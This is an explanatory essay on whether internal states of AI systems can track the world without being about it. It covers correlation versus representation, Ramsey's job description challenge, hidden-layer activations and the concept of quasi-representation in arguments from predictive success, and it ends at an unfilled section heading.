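# Quasi-representation in AI systems: whether internal states can track the world without being about it

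## Correlation, representation and aboutness

The term "quasi-representation" comes from the philosophy of artificial intelligence. Darrell Rowbottom and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI's successes*, use it for entities inside an AI system that would count as representations if they were about anything. They argue that the system's accurate predictions give some reason to believe in such entities. The definition uses two older terms, representation and aboutness, which philosophers of mind have argued over for decades, while machine-learning engineers use "representation" much more freely.

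In cognitive science, a representation is something inside a person, animal or machine that stands for, or is about, something else, usually outside it. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025), an encyclopedia entry, introduces the idea in roughly this way. A memory of a street, for example, represents the street. It is harder to tell whether a pattern of numbers inside a weather-forecasting program represents a storm, because the numbers may only rise and fall with the storm.

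### Tree rings, a fuel gauge and a map

A tree in a temperate climate adds about one ring a year, so the number of rings in its trunk increases with its age. This is a correlation, a statistical link between a state of one thing and a condition in the world. No process in the tree depends on the ring count, and the link would exist even if nobody ever cut the trunk open.

A state tracks something when it correlates with that thing, a system uses the correlation to produce its outputs, and the correlation survives changes in conditions. In a common type of fuel gauge, a float in the tank rises and falls with the petrol and moves a needle on the dashboard. The car and its driver together form a system that uses this correlation, because the driver stops at a filling station when the needle is low. The correlation also holds in town and on the motorway, with a heavy load or a light one, so the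 needle tracks the fuel. A driver whose gauge has broken might instead refuel every 400 miles by the trip meter. Distance since the last fill-up correlates well with the fuel left, and the driver relies on it, but the trip meter does not track the fuel, because a leak in the tank would ruin the correlation.

Some philosophers hold that representing a thing is just having the function of tracking it. *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) lists this view among the current proposals. For AI systems, a weaker sense of "tracking" is more useful because it leaves open whether a tracking state represents anything, which is the question in dispute.

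A traveller in another country can use a street map of Toronto to plan a walk there, because the lines on the map are arranged roughly as the streets are. Yetman (2025) notes in *Representation in large language models* that someone could also use such a map to mop up spilled milk, which has nothing to do with what the map shows. Yetman also notes that the map carries information about many things it does not represent, such as the type of ink available at the factory that printed it. So a state can carry information about something, and a system can use that state, without the state representing that thing to the system.

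Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* contrasts representations, such as maps and thoughts, with mere indicators, such as thermostats and refrigerator lights. A fuel gauge resembles both. It responds mechanically to its cause, as a thermostat does, but it also has a printed scale that drivers read as a sign of how much fuel there is. Philosophers call the gauge's content derived, meaning that it depends on outside interpreters and social conventions, as Sprevak and Fallon explain in *Intro to the Symposium*. No one inside a brain or a neural network reads its states while it works, so if those states are about things, something other than a reader has to make them so.

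### Vehicle, content and error

The vehicle of a representation is the physical or computational state that carries the content, such as the angle of a fuel gauge's needle or the ink on a map. The content is what the representation conveys about its target, such as that the tank is half full. A digital readout of 50% has a different vehicle but the same content. Aboutness, which philosophers also call intentionality, is the relation that directs the representation at this car's tank rather than the next car's, even if both hold the same amount of petrol. An outdated map of Toronto and a current one are about the same city but differ in content.

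Vehicles can be hard to identify. Mace writes in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* that neuroscientists often define them loosely, as neurons, spikes or other patterns of activity. The philosopher Fintan Mallory argues, in the journal issue that Sprevak and Fallon edited, that no one kind of component in a large language model should count as the vehicle.

A representation's content determines its accuracy conditions, the ways the world has to be for the representation to be accurate. "Half full" is accurate only if the tank is half full. A state can therefore misrepresent, which means that it is about something but gets it wrong. Luis Favela and Edouard Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, describe the possibility of misrepresentation as one of the few requirements that philosophers working on the topic agree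 on. If the float in a fuel gauge jams halfway up and the tank then runs dry, the needle still points to half, and the gauge is wrong about the fuel. Tree rings can't be wrong in this way. A tree may add no ring in a severe drought, and a forester who counts the rings will then underestimate its age, but the mistake is the forester's because there was no standard that the rings failed to meet.

Information theory shows why no amount of correlation will supply such a standard. The usual measure of how much one variable reveals about another is mutual information, which Yetman writes as

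I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

H(X) is the average uncertainty about X, in bits, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once Y is known. The difference between them is the mutual information, the amount of information Y carries about X. Let X be whether a tank is low on fuel and Y be whether a warning light is on. Suppose the tank is low half the time, so that H(X) is 1 bit, and the light is right nine times out of ten, whether or not the tank is low. The remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits, so the light carries about 0.53 bits of information about the tank. If the light is rewired to come on when it used to stay off, and to stay off when it used to come on, it is wrong nine times out of ten by ordinary standards, but it still carries 0.53 bits. Mutual information is also symmetrical, so the fuel carries as much information about the light as the light does about the fuel, even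 though nobody thinks the fuel represents the light.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the point with a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for an object on the right. The natural explanation is that their visual system misrepresents where the object is. But their visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so a theory based only on information cannot identify the error.

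A state that correlates with one thing usually correlates with several, which leads to what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate it with a dog and a horse. Suppose that a pattern of brain activity occurs whenever a person sees a dog, and that its content is whatever causes it. Then, in poor light, a horse triggers the pattern. The person seems to have mistaken a horse for a dog. But horses in poor light are now among the pattern's causes, so by the causal account its content is "dog, or horse in poor light", and that content is accurate. The same reasoning makes every apparent error part of the content. Counting only the causes that operate in good conditions does not obviously help, since those conditions must be specified without assuming that the pattern was about dogs all along. The pattern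 also correlates with the light the dog reflects and the image that light forms on the retina, so correlation alone does not determine which of these the pattern is about.

The argument applies to an image classifier just as it does to a brain. Theories of content, including teleosemantics, are attempts to solve the problem in terms of what selection or training shaped a state to do.

### Ramsey's job description challenge

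Even if a theory settled what each state is about, it would not follow that the system treats the state as a representation. William Ramsey presses this point against much of cognitive science in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). As a graduate student in San Diego in the mid-1980s, when researchers there were developing early neural networks, he kept asking how the nodes inside the networks functioned as representations. The usual answer was a shrug and "what else could they be doing?"

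The book turns that exchange into what Ramsey calls the job description challenge. Anyone who claims that a physical state is a representation has to explain how it serves as one in the system that contains it. The explanation must cover what the system does with the state and how the state's content bears on that use. As Ward reads the challenge, a good answer must not be so strict that it excludes states scientists usefully regard as representations, or so lax that representations turn up everywhere.

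Ramsey mainly objects to lax uses of "representation", especially the "receptor notion", on which a state represents whatever reliably triggers it. The immune system reacts reliably to infections, but nobody concludes that its job is to represent them. Ramsey would call such states relay circuits or causal mediators, which pass an influence along. For Ramsey, a symbol in an internal model does count as a representation if the system uses the model to work something out about the thing modelled, much as a traveller uses a map. Ramsey therefore thinks that representations have a real use in older theories of the mind as a symbol-processing computer, but mostly not in theories built on neural networks.

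Ramsey (2015), in *Must cognition be representational?*, argues that cognitive scientists came to treat representations as a requirement, so that a theory without them would not count as a theory of cognition. Researchers who wanted their models to qualify stretched the term to fit. Ramsey complains that people call almost anything a representation if input activates it and it plays some intermediate part in the processing. A network's nodes and connection weights affect what it does, but in Ramsey's view transmitting activation from one place to another is not enough to count as representing.

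Not everyone accepts this. Ward cites Robert Rupert, who replies that a theoretical term need not match the everyday notion of representation, and that detectors can be genuine representations when they belong to a cognitive system. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, argues that the states researchers find in biological and artificial networks do meet Ramsey's demand. But in a recent paper that Sprevak and Fallon summarise, Ramsey and the neuroscientist John Krakauer maintain that explanations based on causal mediators are as predictive and explanatory as those based on neural representations, at least for the tests neuroscientists have proposed so far.

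Rupert's reply has some force against the appeal to everyday usage. It is weaker against the charge of emptiness, because even someone who counts detectors as representations needs a reason for not counting immune cells too.

### Activations, weights and hidden layers

The charge applies to present-day AI more directly than to most of the theories Ramsey had in view. A neural network is a long calculation in layers. Each unit in a layer takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total, such as replacing any negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation. For a unit with incoming numbers x₁, x₂ and so on,

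activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where the w's are the weights, b is a constant and f is the simple function. Training sets the weights and the constants. It changes them slightly, over and over, in directions that reduce the network's errors on examples. In the ordinary case they then stay fixed, while the activations are new for every input. Hidden layers are the ones between input and output, and no engineer specifies in advance what their activations should be.

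A network that labels photographs takes a grid of pixel values as input. After training, units in early layers may respond to edges, and units in later layers to parts of objects. The standard description of this process already uses the disputed word "representation". Landau and Keren quote a much-cited 2015 paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues that defines deep learning, the use of networks with many layers, as a kind of representation learning in which each layer turns the representation below it into a slightly more abstract one. By that definition, any hidden layer is a representation simply because it is a layer.

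Baker and colleagues state the rule behind this usage. At the most permissive of the three levels they distinguish, any non-constant function of some data counts as a representation of that data. The activations in a hidden layer depend on the input, so they represent it. By the same rule, a person's heart rate represents excitement, and green leaves represent past sunshine. The rule lets engineers ask whether one encoding keeps more of the relevant information than another, or separates different factors more cleanly, without first settling a question in the philosophy of mind.

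The stricter levels add conditions about use. One condition is that the information should be relevant to the system's goals and in a format that later stages could use. The retina's output contains enough information to identify an object, but identifying it takes much further processing, so the output fails the condition on format. The strictest level requires that the system use the state, meaning that the state affects later processing and eventually behaviour. A hidden layer can pass the permissive test and fail this one, since a network may compute a quantity that has no effect on its output.

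Nina Poth and Annika Schuster, writing in the same collection as Krakauer and Ramsey, argue that AI research uses a different concept of representation from cognitive science and the philosophy of science, one that treats meaning, misrepresentation and use differently. If they are right, an engineer who says a network has learned a representation of dogs and a philosopher who denies it may not disagree about the network.

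### How researchers use the word

Brain scientists are no more consistent in how they use "representation". In The Transmitter's *What are we talking about?*, sixteen researchers from neuroscience, philosophy and neighbouring fields report that their colleagues apply the word to anything from a simple correlation between a neural response and a stimulus to a full model of the world that works without current input.

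Favela and Machery ran an experiment on how researchers describe brain responses. They sent 14,338 recruitment emails, advertised on blogs and mailing lists, and got 736 completed surveys. Their analysis covers neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. Each participant read four short accounts of an experiment that recorded a brain's response to pictures, mainly of faces and houses. After each account, participants rated six descriptions of the response on a seven-point scale: that it represented the stimulus, was about it, identified it, carried information about it, responded to it, or processed it.

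When asked directly, an overwhelming majority of survey respondents said that cognition involves representations, but they were more hesitant about particular cases. Neuroscientists and psychologists agreed that the brain responded to the stimulus, processed it and carried information about it, but their average answer for "represents", "is about" and "identifies" was "neither agree nor disagree". Ratings clustered around the middle of the scale, so this average did not result from a split between strong agreement and strong disagreement.

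Favela and Machery also varied features of the scenarios that philosophers consider important. Participants answered in much the same way whether the response came from a single neuron or a whole brain area. Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" when the area responded only to faces than when it also responded to houses, but the difference was not statistically significant among neuroscientists. Describing the area as part of a wider network for recognising faces had no detectable effect on the use of "represents", although Ramsey's challenge concerns what the rest of the system does with a state. In the last scenario, an area that responds to faces responded once to a house, which many philosophers would consider a candidate for misrepresentation. Neuroscientists and psychologists tended not to call the response erroneous under any of the six descriptions, while philosophers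 were less reluctant to do so.

Favela and Machery tentatively conclude that the concept of representation is imprecise, perhaps too imprecise to separate representations from natural signs such as smoke. But experts may also have answered neutrally because a few lines about a brain scan did not give them enough information to judge. Andrew Richmond (2023), in a commentary on the study, accepts that the respondents did not sort brain activity cleanly into representational and non-representational, but does not think this makes the concept useless. Favela and Machery have since softened their view. The Transmitter (2025), introducing a podcast with them, describes a follow-up paper in which they suggest that varied usage may be acceptable and may even help disciplines talk to each other. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, also defend loose usage, arguing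 that it keeps options open while the science is young.

Whichever explanation is right, the ratings don't fit easily into a division between mere correlation and representation. Experts readily said that a brain state carried information and took part in processing, but would neither affirm nor deny that it was about anything. The hidden layers of a trained network give similar grounds for hesitation.

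### Realism and anti-realism

How much to believe about such states is also a question in the philosophy of science, where the standard examples include atoms and genes. Scientific realists hold that successful science gives roughly true accounts of the world, including the parts nobody can observe. Anti-realists hold that predictive success is not sufficient reason to believe what a theory says about the unobservable. An anti-realist can use atomic theory to predict how gases behave and still suspend judgement about atoms. Mental representations have long raised the same doubt, because psychologists infer them from behaviour. Aizawa's *Evidence for Representation* traces this doubt through the empiricist tradition to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner.

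An engineer with access to an AI system's network can print out every activation and weight, so there is no doubt that its internal states exist. But the printout doesn't show whether those states are about anything. Rowbottom and colleagues design their argument not to depend on the answer, and they present it as one that anti-realists can accept, as can selective realists, who believe only in the parts of a theory that produce its success.

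## What a quasi-representation is

Darrell Rowbottom, a philosopher at Lingnan University, introduced the term in March 2025, in a talk at a workshop that the AI & Humanity Lab had announced as the *Philosophy of AI in Asia Workshop*. In 2024, Rowbottom, William Peden and André Curtis-Trudel had argued that an AI system that predicts well probably represents its subject accurately. They thought this inference was as good as the familiar one that a successful scientific theory is roughly true. In the abstract of the talk, *What’s hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, Rowbottom announces two doubts about that comparison and a new argument built on a concept "which I dub quasi-representation". Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel published a developed version of this work in *Synthese* in April 2026.

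The word "represents" was a weak point in the 2024 argument. Many philosophers of science think that nothing represents anything unless someone uses it to do so. Ronald Giere, for instance, argued that similarity alone can't make a model a representation, because any two things are similar in some respect and because similarity is mutual. A model aeroplane and a real one resemble each other equally, but only the model represents. Giere's solution was to include the scientists who decide which similarities matter and for what purpose, but no scientist does this for the hidden layers of a network.

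Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel replied that representation requires aboutness but not anyone's intentions. The main naturalistic theories of mental content explain aboutness in terms of causes, structure or function, and they could apply to networks as well as to brains. But the argument then depended on those theories, so a critic who rejected all of them could block the conclusion without disputing any of the system's predictions.

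The newer argument avoids the problem because its conclusion is weaker. *Explaining AI’s successes* defines quasi-representations as "entities that would count as representations if they embodied aboutness relations". This definition leaves open whether a network's states embody such relations.

### What remains without aboutness

Definitions of the form "would count as X if Y" need careful reading. It is fair to say that a perfect counterfeit coin would count as money if the mint had issued it, meaning that it lacks only the right origin. But a button would also count as money if the mint had issued it as money. Similarly, a pebble would count as a representation if it were about something, as when a general uses one to stand for a regiment.

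To exclude the pebble, one has to keep everything else about it fixed and ask whether aboutness is the only thing missing. Suppose that, according to some theory, a state is a representation if it is about something and also meets certain further conditions, C. Then

representation = aboutness + C,

quasi-representation = C.

The worry that the definition admits everything comes from the case where C is empty, since every object then qualifies as a quasi-representation. A pebble on a beach does not qualify if C includes anything substantial.

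Theories differ over what belongs in C, but for states inside an AI system it has to cover at least structure, fit with a target and a role in processing. Suppose a network forecasts tomorrow's temperature, and one of its hidden units might stand in for today's air pressure. The unit needs structure in the minimal sense that its activation varies across inputs, because a constant activation would be the same for high and low pressure. Its activation also has to fit the target, for example by being higher when the pressure is higher. And the unit needs a role in processing, which means that later layers rely on its activation and scrambling it would change the forecast.

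One theory that includes all of this in C concerns S-representations, internal states whose structure mirrors that of their targets, as a map's does. *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)* describes them as components of a mechanism, roughly neural or computational structures inside a system that processes information. On this account, the conditions are jointly sufficient for being a representation but not necessary, so other kinds are possible and a quasi-representation need not resemble a map.

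The engineering sense of "representation" is a little too loose to define C. For Landau and Keren, a representation is data encoded inside a model in a form the model can use. That covers structure and a possible role, but it allows the data to be inaccurate. A network trained on scrambled weather records encodes them and uses the encoding, though its states may not fit anything in the atmosphere.

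In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) instead take "quasi-" to mean that a state has what the philosopher Mauricio Suárez calls representational force, but without aboutness. On Suárez's account, A represents B only if A's force points towards B and A allows competent, informed people to draw specific inferences about B. A map of Toronto points to Toronto and allows its readers to work out which streets cross. But this pointing looks very much like aboutness, so it is hard to see what would be left of it without aboutness. The capacity to support inferences is a better candidate for what a quasi-representation keeps. A network's hidden states could have that capacity if someone who knew how to decode them could use them to work out facts about the weather.

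Inferences alone may not be enough, however. Sartori, in *Smugglers of reference*, discusses the objection that accounts like Suárez's must rely on some more substantial relation between a representation and its target, such as similarity or denotation. For quasi-representations, relying on similarity would be harmless, because fit is itself a kind of similarity, but relying on denotation, the relation between a name and the thing it names, would reintroduce aboutness.

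Pizzochero and Ratti also compare quasi-representations with what Daniel Dennett calls real patterns. For Dennett, a pattern in some data is real if there is a more efficient description of the data than the full list. His example is a picture made up of 900 black or white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but if the dots form five evenly spaced black bars, a shorter description is enough, perhaps the number and width of the bars plus corrections for any stray dots.

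The comparison with real patterns helps explain fit, since a network that has detected the bars has detected something that is in the data. But the bars are in the picture whether or not any network processes it, while a quasi-representation is a state of the network that matches the bars and affects what the network does next. Real patterns are therefore better candidates for what quasi-representations fit than for the quasi-representations themselves.

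It also matters whether the question is about a whole model or a part of one. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that people who call deep learning models representations conflate a functional conception, which concerns what something does in a system, with a relational one, which concerns how it relates to a target. Duede concludes that these models represent their targets in the relational sense, as highly idealised models. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) uses "scientific representation" to mean something that licenses surrogative inferences, which are conclusions people draw about a target by studying a stand-in for it.

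A forecasting system as a whole could be about the atmosphere because meteorologists use it to study the atmosphere. It would not follow that any particular activation in its hidden layers was about anything, just as a clock shows the time although none of its screws does. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel's quasi-representations are hidden inside the system, so establishing that the whole model is about the atmosphere would not establish whether they are about anything.

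Cognitive science has a closely related notion. Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* treats the vehicles of representation in the brain as real and gives a pragmatic account of their content, in which content depends partly on what theorists want to explain. Egan still calls the vehicles representations, whereas Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel could call them quasi-representations and take no view on their content.

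### Accuracy for a state that is about nothing

In the ordinary sense, only a state with content can be accurate. The conclusion of the 2024 argument was that a successful system probably represents its target accurately. In the 2026 version, as Pizzochero and Ratti set it out, the conclusion is that the system probably quasi-represents its targets. If quasi-representation is to explain good predictions, it needs a substitute for accuracy, because a very poor match with the targets would not explain them.

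Suppose a hidden unit has activations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on three days when the temperature in Lisbon is 10, 25 and 40 degrees. Multiplying each activation by 50 gives the temperature exactly. On a fourth day the activation is 0.6, which the same rule converts to 30 degrees, but the temperature is 33. If the unit is about the temperature in Lisbon, it is wrong by three degrees. Even if it is about nothing, the rule's result still differs from the temperature by three degrees, and engineers can measure that gap and check whether larger gaps go with worse forecasts.

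A quasi-representation can therefore be "accurate" in the sense that the gap is small. That is, the state would be accurate if it were about the temperature and its content were its value multiplied by 50.

But the size of the gap depends on a target and a conversion rule, and the unit determines neither. With a complicated enough rule, the same four activations would match the price of coffee on those four days. Fixing the rule in advance and testing it on new days eliminates nearly all such coincidences, but not matches with quantities that rise and fall with the temperature, such as ice-cream sales. In a cold week with a big festival, the unit would match ice-cream sales poorly. That mismatch would not be an error if the unit were about the temperature, and if the unit is about nothing, the mismatch shows only that it fits the temperature better than it fits the sales.

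Something else has to determine the target, and in this argument it is the task. Pizzochero and Ratti specify that a system quasi-represents its task-related targets. For example, people who want a temperature forecast compare the network's outputs with thermometer readings and look inside it for states that fit temperatures. The users supply the standard, just as people supply the scale on a fuel gauge. An anti-realist about content can accept this, because it requires only that people have purposes and that some states fit better than others.

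An experiment by Pizzochero and Ratti shows how the same states can have several candidate targets. They trained a network to detect breast cancer metastases in small images of lymph node tissue from one Dutch hospital, using pathologists' labels as the independent standard of correctness. They measured the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen cancerous image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It was 0.98 on new slides from the same hospital and 0.94 on 34,904 images from a second hospital, which prepares and stains its slides differently.

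Going by the first result alone, the network's internal states might fit the first hospital's way of preparing slides about as well as they fit cancer. The second result makes cancer, or some tissue feature that goes with it, the better match, because the network kept most of its success when the staining changed. Pizzochero and Ratti point out that the quasi-representation of the intended target is hard to separate from everything else an opaque system has picked up. This resembles the disjunction problem for theories of content, which have to find a fact that makes the state about cancer and not about stains. The problem is less serious here because a quasi-representation doesn't require such a fact, and a state may fit both to some degree.

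### An inclusive and an exclusive reading

The definition of a quasi-representation, as something that would count as a representation if it were about something, has two readings. On an inclusive reading, it covers a street map, which is a representation and is about a city. On an exclusive reading, it covers only states that lack aboutness, much as a quasi-official body is not an official one. Ordinary usage of the prefix favours the exclusive reading, and so does the phrase "without the 'aboutness'" in Pizzochero and Ratti's gloss.

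Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel need the inclusive reading because their main claim is that replacing representations with quasi-representations yields a weaker and therefore more plausible argument. One conclusion is weaker than another if the second implies the first but not the reverse. "The network contains representations" implies "the network contains quasi-representations" only if every representation is also a quasi-representation.

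Suppose, for illustration, that given a system's success, there is a 50% chance that its states have everything a representation needs, a 30% chance that they have everything except aboutness, and a 20% chance that they lack something more. The probability that they are representations is then 50%. On the inclusive reading, the probability that they are quasi-representations is 80%, and it would be at least as high as the probability that they are representations whatever figures we chose. On the exclusive reading, it is only 30%, so the states are less likely to be quasi-representations than representations.

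On the exclusive reading, the conclusion would also imply that a network's states are about nothing, which predictive success cannot support. States with the right structure, fit and role should produce good forecasts whether or not they also have aboutness. The conclusion was supposed to be acceptable to both sides, but anyone who believes the states do have aboutness would have to reject it.

On some theories, the exclusive class would be empty. Suppose aboutness consists in a state's structural match with a thing and the system's use of that match. Then any state with structure, fit and role is already about something, so no state can lack only aboutness. This is not a problem on the inclusive reading, because quasi-representations and representations turn out to be the same things, and Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel have established more than they set out to. At the other extreme, some theories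 hold that aboutness requires consciousness or somebody's intentions. On those theories, networks may contain many quasi-representations but no representations.

According to Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel, the argument can suit both selective realists and anti-realists because philosophers can spell out quasi-representation "in thin terms". A thin version might require only that some arrangement of states inside the network matches an arrangement in the observed data, and that the outputs depend on the internal arrangement. A thicker version might require a match with hidden causes of the data. An anti-realist could accept that a network quasi-represents temperature readings in the thin sense without believing that anything inside it corresponds to the processes that produce them. But a thinner version explains less about why the system does well on new data.

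### Tree rings, an ant, an orrery and a lookup table

Tree rings have structure and fit but lack the role that a quasi-representation needs. The sequence of wide and narrow rings matches the sequence of good and bad growing years closely enough for researchers to date old timber by it. In many trees the outer rings also carry water up the trunk, but the tree would grow no differently if the widths of its oldest rings had come in another order. Nothing the tree does depends on the match between rings and years, so its rings are not quasi-representations. A computer program that measures the rings in a photograph and reports the tree's age does depend on that match, so the ring widths it stores are quasi-representations.

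In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam described an ant whose path across a patch of sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and has no intention of drawing anyone. Putnam concluded that the trail does not depict Churchill and that resemblance alone does not make one thing about another.

The ant's trail is a hard case for the definition. If the trail were about Churchill, it would be a picture of him, and a picture doesn't need a role in any system's processing. So by the literal wording, the trail lacks only aboutness and is a quasi-representation. But Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel want quasi-representations to underpin a system's predictions, and no system uses the trail's likeness to Churchill to produce anything. If the definition also requires a role in processing, the trail is not a quasi-representation but at most a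 quasi-picture.

An orrery is a mechanical model of the planets. Imagine that minerals and falling rock have, by a very unlikely accident, formed a working one in a cave, where nobody has seen it. A stream turns a wheel, and the wheel drives three arms around a centre. For each turn of the slowest arm, the middle arm makes about two and a half turns and the fastest about 29 and a half, which matches the orbits of Saturn, Jupiter and the Earth. The two slower arms therefore line up about once every 20 turns of the fastest, just as Jupiter and Saturn line up in the sky about once every 20 years.

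The parts that set these speeds are quasi-representations of the planets' orbital periods. Their proportions match those of the periods, and the positions of the arms depend on the parts. If a visiting astronomer started using the device to predict when the planets will line up, the parts would become about the planets without any physical change, in the derived way that a fuel gauge is about petrol. The parts count as quasi-representations regardless of where they came from, so an accidental copy of a trained network would also have quasi-representations, even though it had no training history.

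The arms in the cave line up with the planets even when no one is there to consult them, and the proportions of the parts explain why. This counts as a success, though it might seem odd to call it one. The astronomer adds a use for the match. The ant's trail has nothing like the arms, because nothing further happens as a result of its shape.

A lookup table is harder to classify. A program might store the time of every high tide at a harbour for a year and return the stored time when a user enters a date. Each entry has a role, because it determines an answer, and each fits a particular tide. But the relations among the entries don't affect the answers. An engineer could scatter the entries at random through the computer's memory, and every answer would be the same as long as each date stayed attached to its time. The table also contains nothing that corresponds to the Moon, whose pull is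 the main cause of the tides. Each entry is therefore a minimal quasi-representation of a single tide, but the table contains no quasi-representation of what produces tides. A program that calculated the times from the positions of the Moon and the Sun could give identical answers and would contain such a quasi-representation.

A table must also contain every case beforehand. To classify every possible picture made of 900 black or white dots, it would need 2⁹⁰⁰ rows, a number with 271 digits. A table of manageable size that stored only training examples would have no entry for a new picture. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel deal with such tables by assuming, as Pizzochero and Ratti report, that a deep learning model cannot count as empirically successful merely because it gets the items in its training set right.

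### Quasi-belief, directedness without content, and registration

David Chalmers has also described a state that can fall short of full representation, which he calls a quasi-belief. A system has a quasi-belief that it is raining if an observer can make good sense of its behaviour by treating it as believing that it is raining. A chatbot that recommends an umbrella and advises against a picnic might qualify. Interpretivists hold that being interpretable in this way is what it is to have a belief. Chalmers's quasi-interpretivism is more cautious, because it treats interpretability as sufficient only for a quasi-belief and leaves open whether the system also has a belief.

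In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers answers the objection that AI systems have no propositional attitudes, states such as believing or hoping that something is the case. He thinks AI systems, and even thermostats, clearly have goals and representations in some sense, whether or not they have beliefs, desires or consciousness. Attitudes in this weaker sense may help people predict and explain what a system does "while bypassing many debates over AI minds". Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel have a similar motive for setting aboutness aside.

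A quasi-belief, however, has a content that can be put into a sentence, such as that it is raining, but its definition requires nothing in particular inside the system. A quasi-representation requires the right internal state but has no content, so neither implies the other. Ned Block described a machine that converses by looking up each reply in an immense list of sensible conversations. If only behaviour counts, the machine has quasi-beliefs about the rain, although none of its internal states has a structure that fits the weather. The orrery in the cave contains quasi-representations, but it does not behave as though it believed anything.

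Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin are enactivists, meaning they explain the mind through the activity of a whole organism in its surroundings. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), they argue that basic minds, such as those of simple organisms, can be directed at things without having content. On their view, a frog that snaps at a passing fly is directed at the fly because evolution shaped its response to such insects. But the frog has no internal state with the content that a fly is present, so nothing in it is true or false.

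A critical blog post, *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, distinguishes this position from several milder ones. One is that the mind interacts causally with the body and its environment, which the post calls true but trivial. Another, which it treats as more substantive, is that parts of the body and environment are literally parts of the mind. Hutto and Myin go further, holding that the mind is embodied in a way that rules out representationalism, the view that cognition works through representations. According to the post, they offer little new support for this, and part of their case comes from the work of Rodney Brooks, who built robots that moved around without a detailed internal model of their surroundings.

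Hutto and Myin accept directedness without content. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel instead keep the internal states that might have carried content, but do not require them to be directed at anything. Directedness in Hutto and Myin's sense does not imply quasi-representation. A frog could be directed at flies through the way its whole body responds to them, with no internal state that fits a fly's position. But the two can occur together. Hutto and Myin accept that internal states covary with an animal's surroundings, and deny only that covariation amounts to content. If some of those states also have enough structure and guide the frog's tongue, they are quasi-representations, and Hutto and Myin could accept this without giving up their main thesis.

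Tyler Burge's notion of sensory registration, from *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), looks closer still. Burge says a state registers a condition if it correlates with the condition, depends on it causally and has the function of doing so. A bacterium that swims towards light registers the light's intensity. Burge does not regard this as representation, because he thinks perceptual representation begins with constancies, which are capacities to pick out the same property through large changes in stimulation. A lump of coal in bright sunshine sends more light to the eye than a sheet of white paper in a dim room, but people still see the coal as black and the paper as white. A ranking based only on the amount of light registered would have the coal as the lighter of the two.

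On Burge's theory, registration is not quasi-representation, even though it keeps correlation and function and drops aboutness. The bacterium lacks the processing that produces constancies, which is among the further conditions, C, so its state would fall short of perception even if it gained aboutness and nothing else changed. On a less demanding theory, which allows reliable detectors to be representations, the same state is a quasi-representation. Some AI systems come closer than the bacterium to meeting Burge's standard. An image classifier that gives an object the same label in sunshine and in shadow has at least the beginnings of a constancy.

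### Whether the prefix hides differences

Burge's bacterium lacks more than one thing, and the same may be true of AI systems. A weather forecaster's thought about a storm differs in many ways from a pattern of activations in a network. The forecaster can recall the storm years later, connect it with a flooded cellar, argue about it with a colleague and realise that an earlier opinion was mistaken. Calling the network's state a quasi-representation makes these differences easy to overlook, because the term suggests a human representation that lacks only aboutness. The prefix can also mislead in the opposite direction by suggesting an inferior imitation, when some of the network's states may match the atmosphere more closely than anything in the forecaster's head.

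Defenders of the term can reply that it only sets a question aside. On the inclusive reading, the forecaster's brain also contains quasi-representations, so the term doesn't distinguish people from machines. It also doesn't imply that two quasi-representations work in the same way, just as "mammal" doesn't imply that bats and whales do. Anyone can still compare memory, learning or self-correction in people and networks.

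This answers the charge as far as the definition goes, but readers will probably still take the word to mean "not quite a representation". A writer who moves from "the network has quasi-representations" to "the network has no representations" has changed the definition. Giving two states the same label also doesn't show that they have the same explanation. Chalmers thinks that representational notions in general are very useful for explaining both humans and AI systems, but how far one explanation covers both depends on what their states have in common.

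An engineer might ask why either word is needed, since the weights and activations already determine everything a network does. Chalmers considers this objection to propositional attitudes and answers that the same could be true of humans, who would still explain one another by their beliefs and wants. His answer applies less directly to quasi-representations, because beliefs and wants explain behavior largely through their content. We explain why a forecaster cancelled a particular picnic by citing the thought that it would rain on that picnic. An explanation that cited only a state that matched rainfall but was about nothing would be incomplete.

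Predictive success may be easier to explain without content, since it is a match between a system's outputs and what happens in the world. A calculation of the tides from the positions of the Moon and the Sun matches the actual tides because it fits the way tides arise, and it would still match them if its numbers were about nothing.

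## The argument from predictive success

A calculation that fits the way tides arise will predict them well. The no miracles argument reasons in the other direction, from good predictions to the conclusion that whatever produced them fits the world. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart gave an early version in the 1960s. Physicists who assume that electrons exist can predict much of what happens in their laboratories, and Smart thought it would take a cosmic coincidence for things to behave this way if electrons did not exist. Hilary Putnam introduced the word "miracle" in a passage published in 1975, arguing that without realism nobody could explain why science works so well.

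Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) point out in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* that both versions leave open what counts as success and what the argument is about. Some philosophers, such as Alan Musgrave, count only novel predictions as success, while others, such as John Maynard Keynes, also gave credit for fitting data that scientists already had. The argument might concern one theory, a group of theories or the whole of science, and the argument about a single theory has a flaw that can be shown with basic probability theory.

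### A single theory and the base rate fallacy

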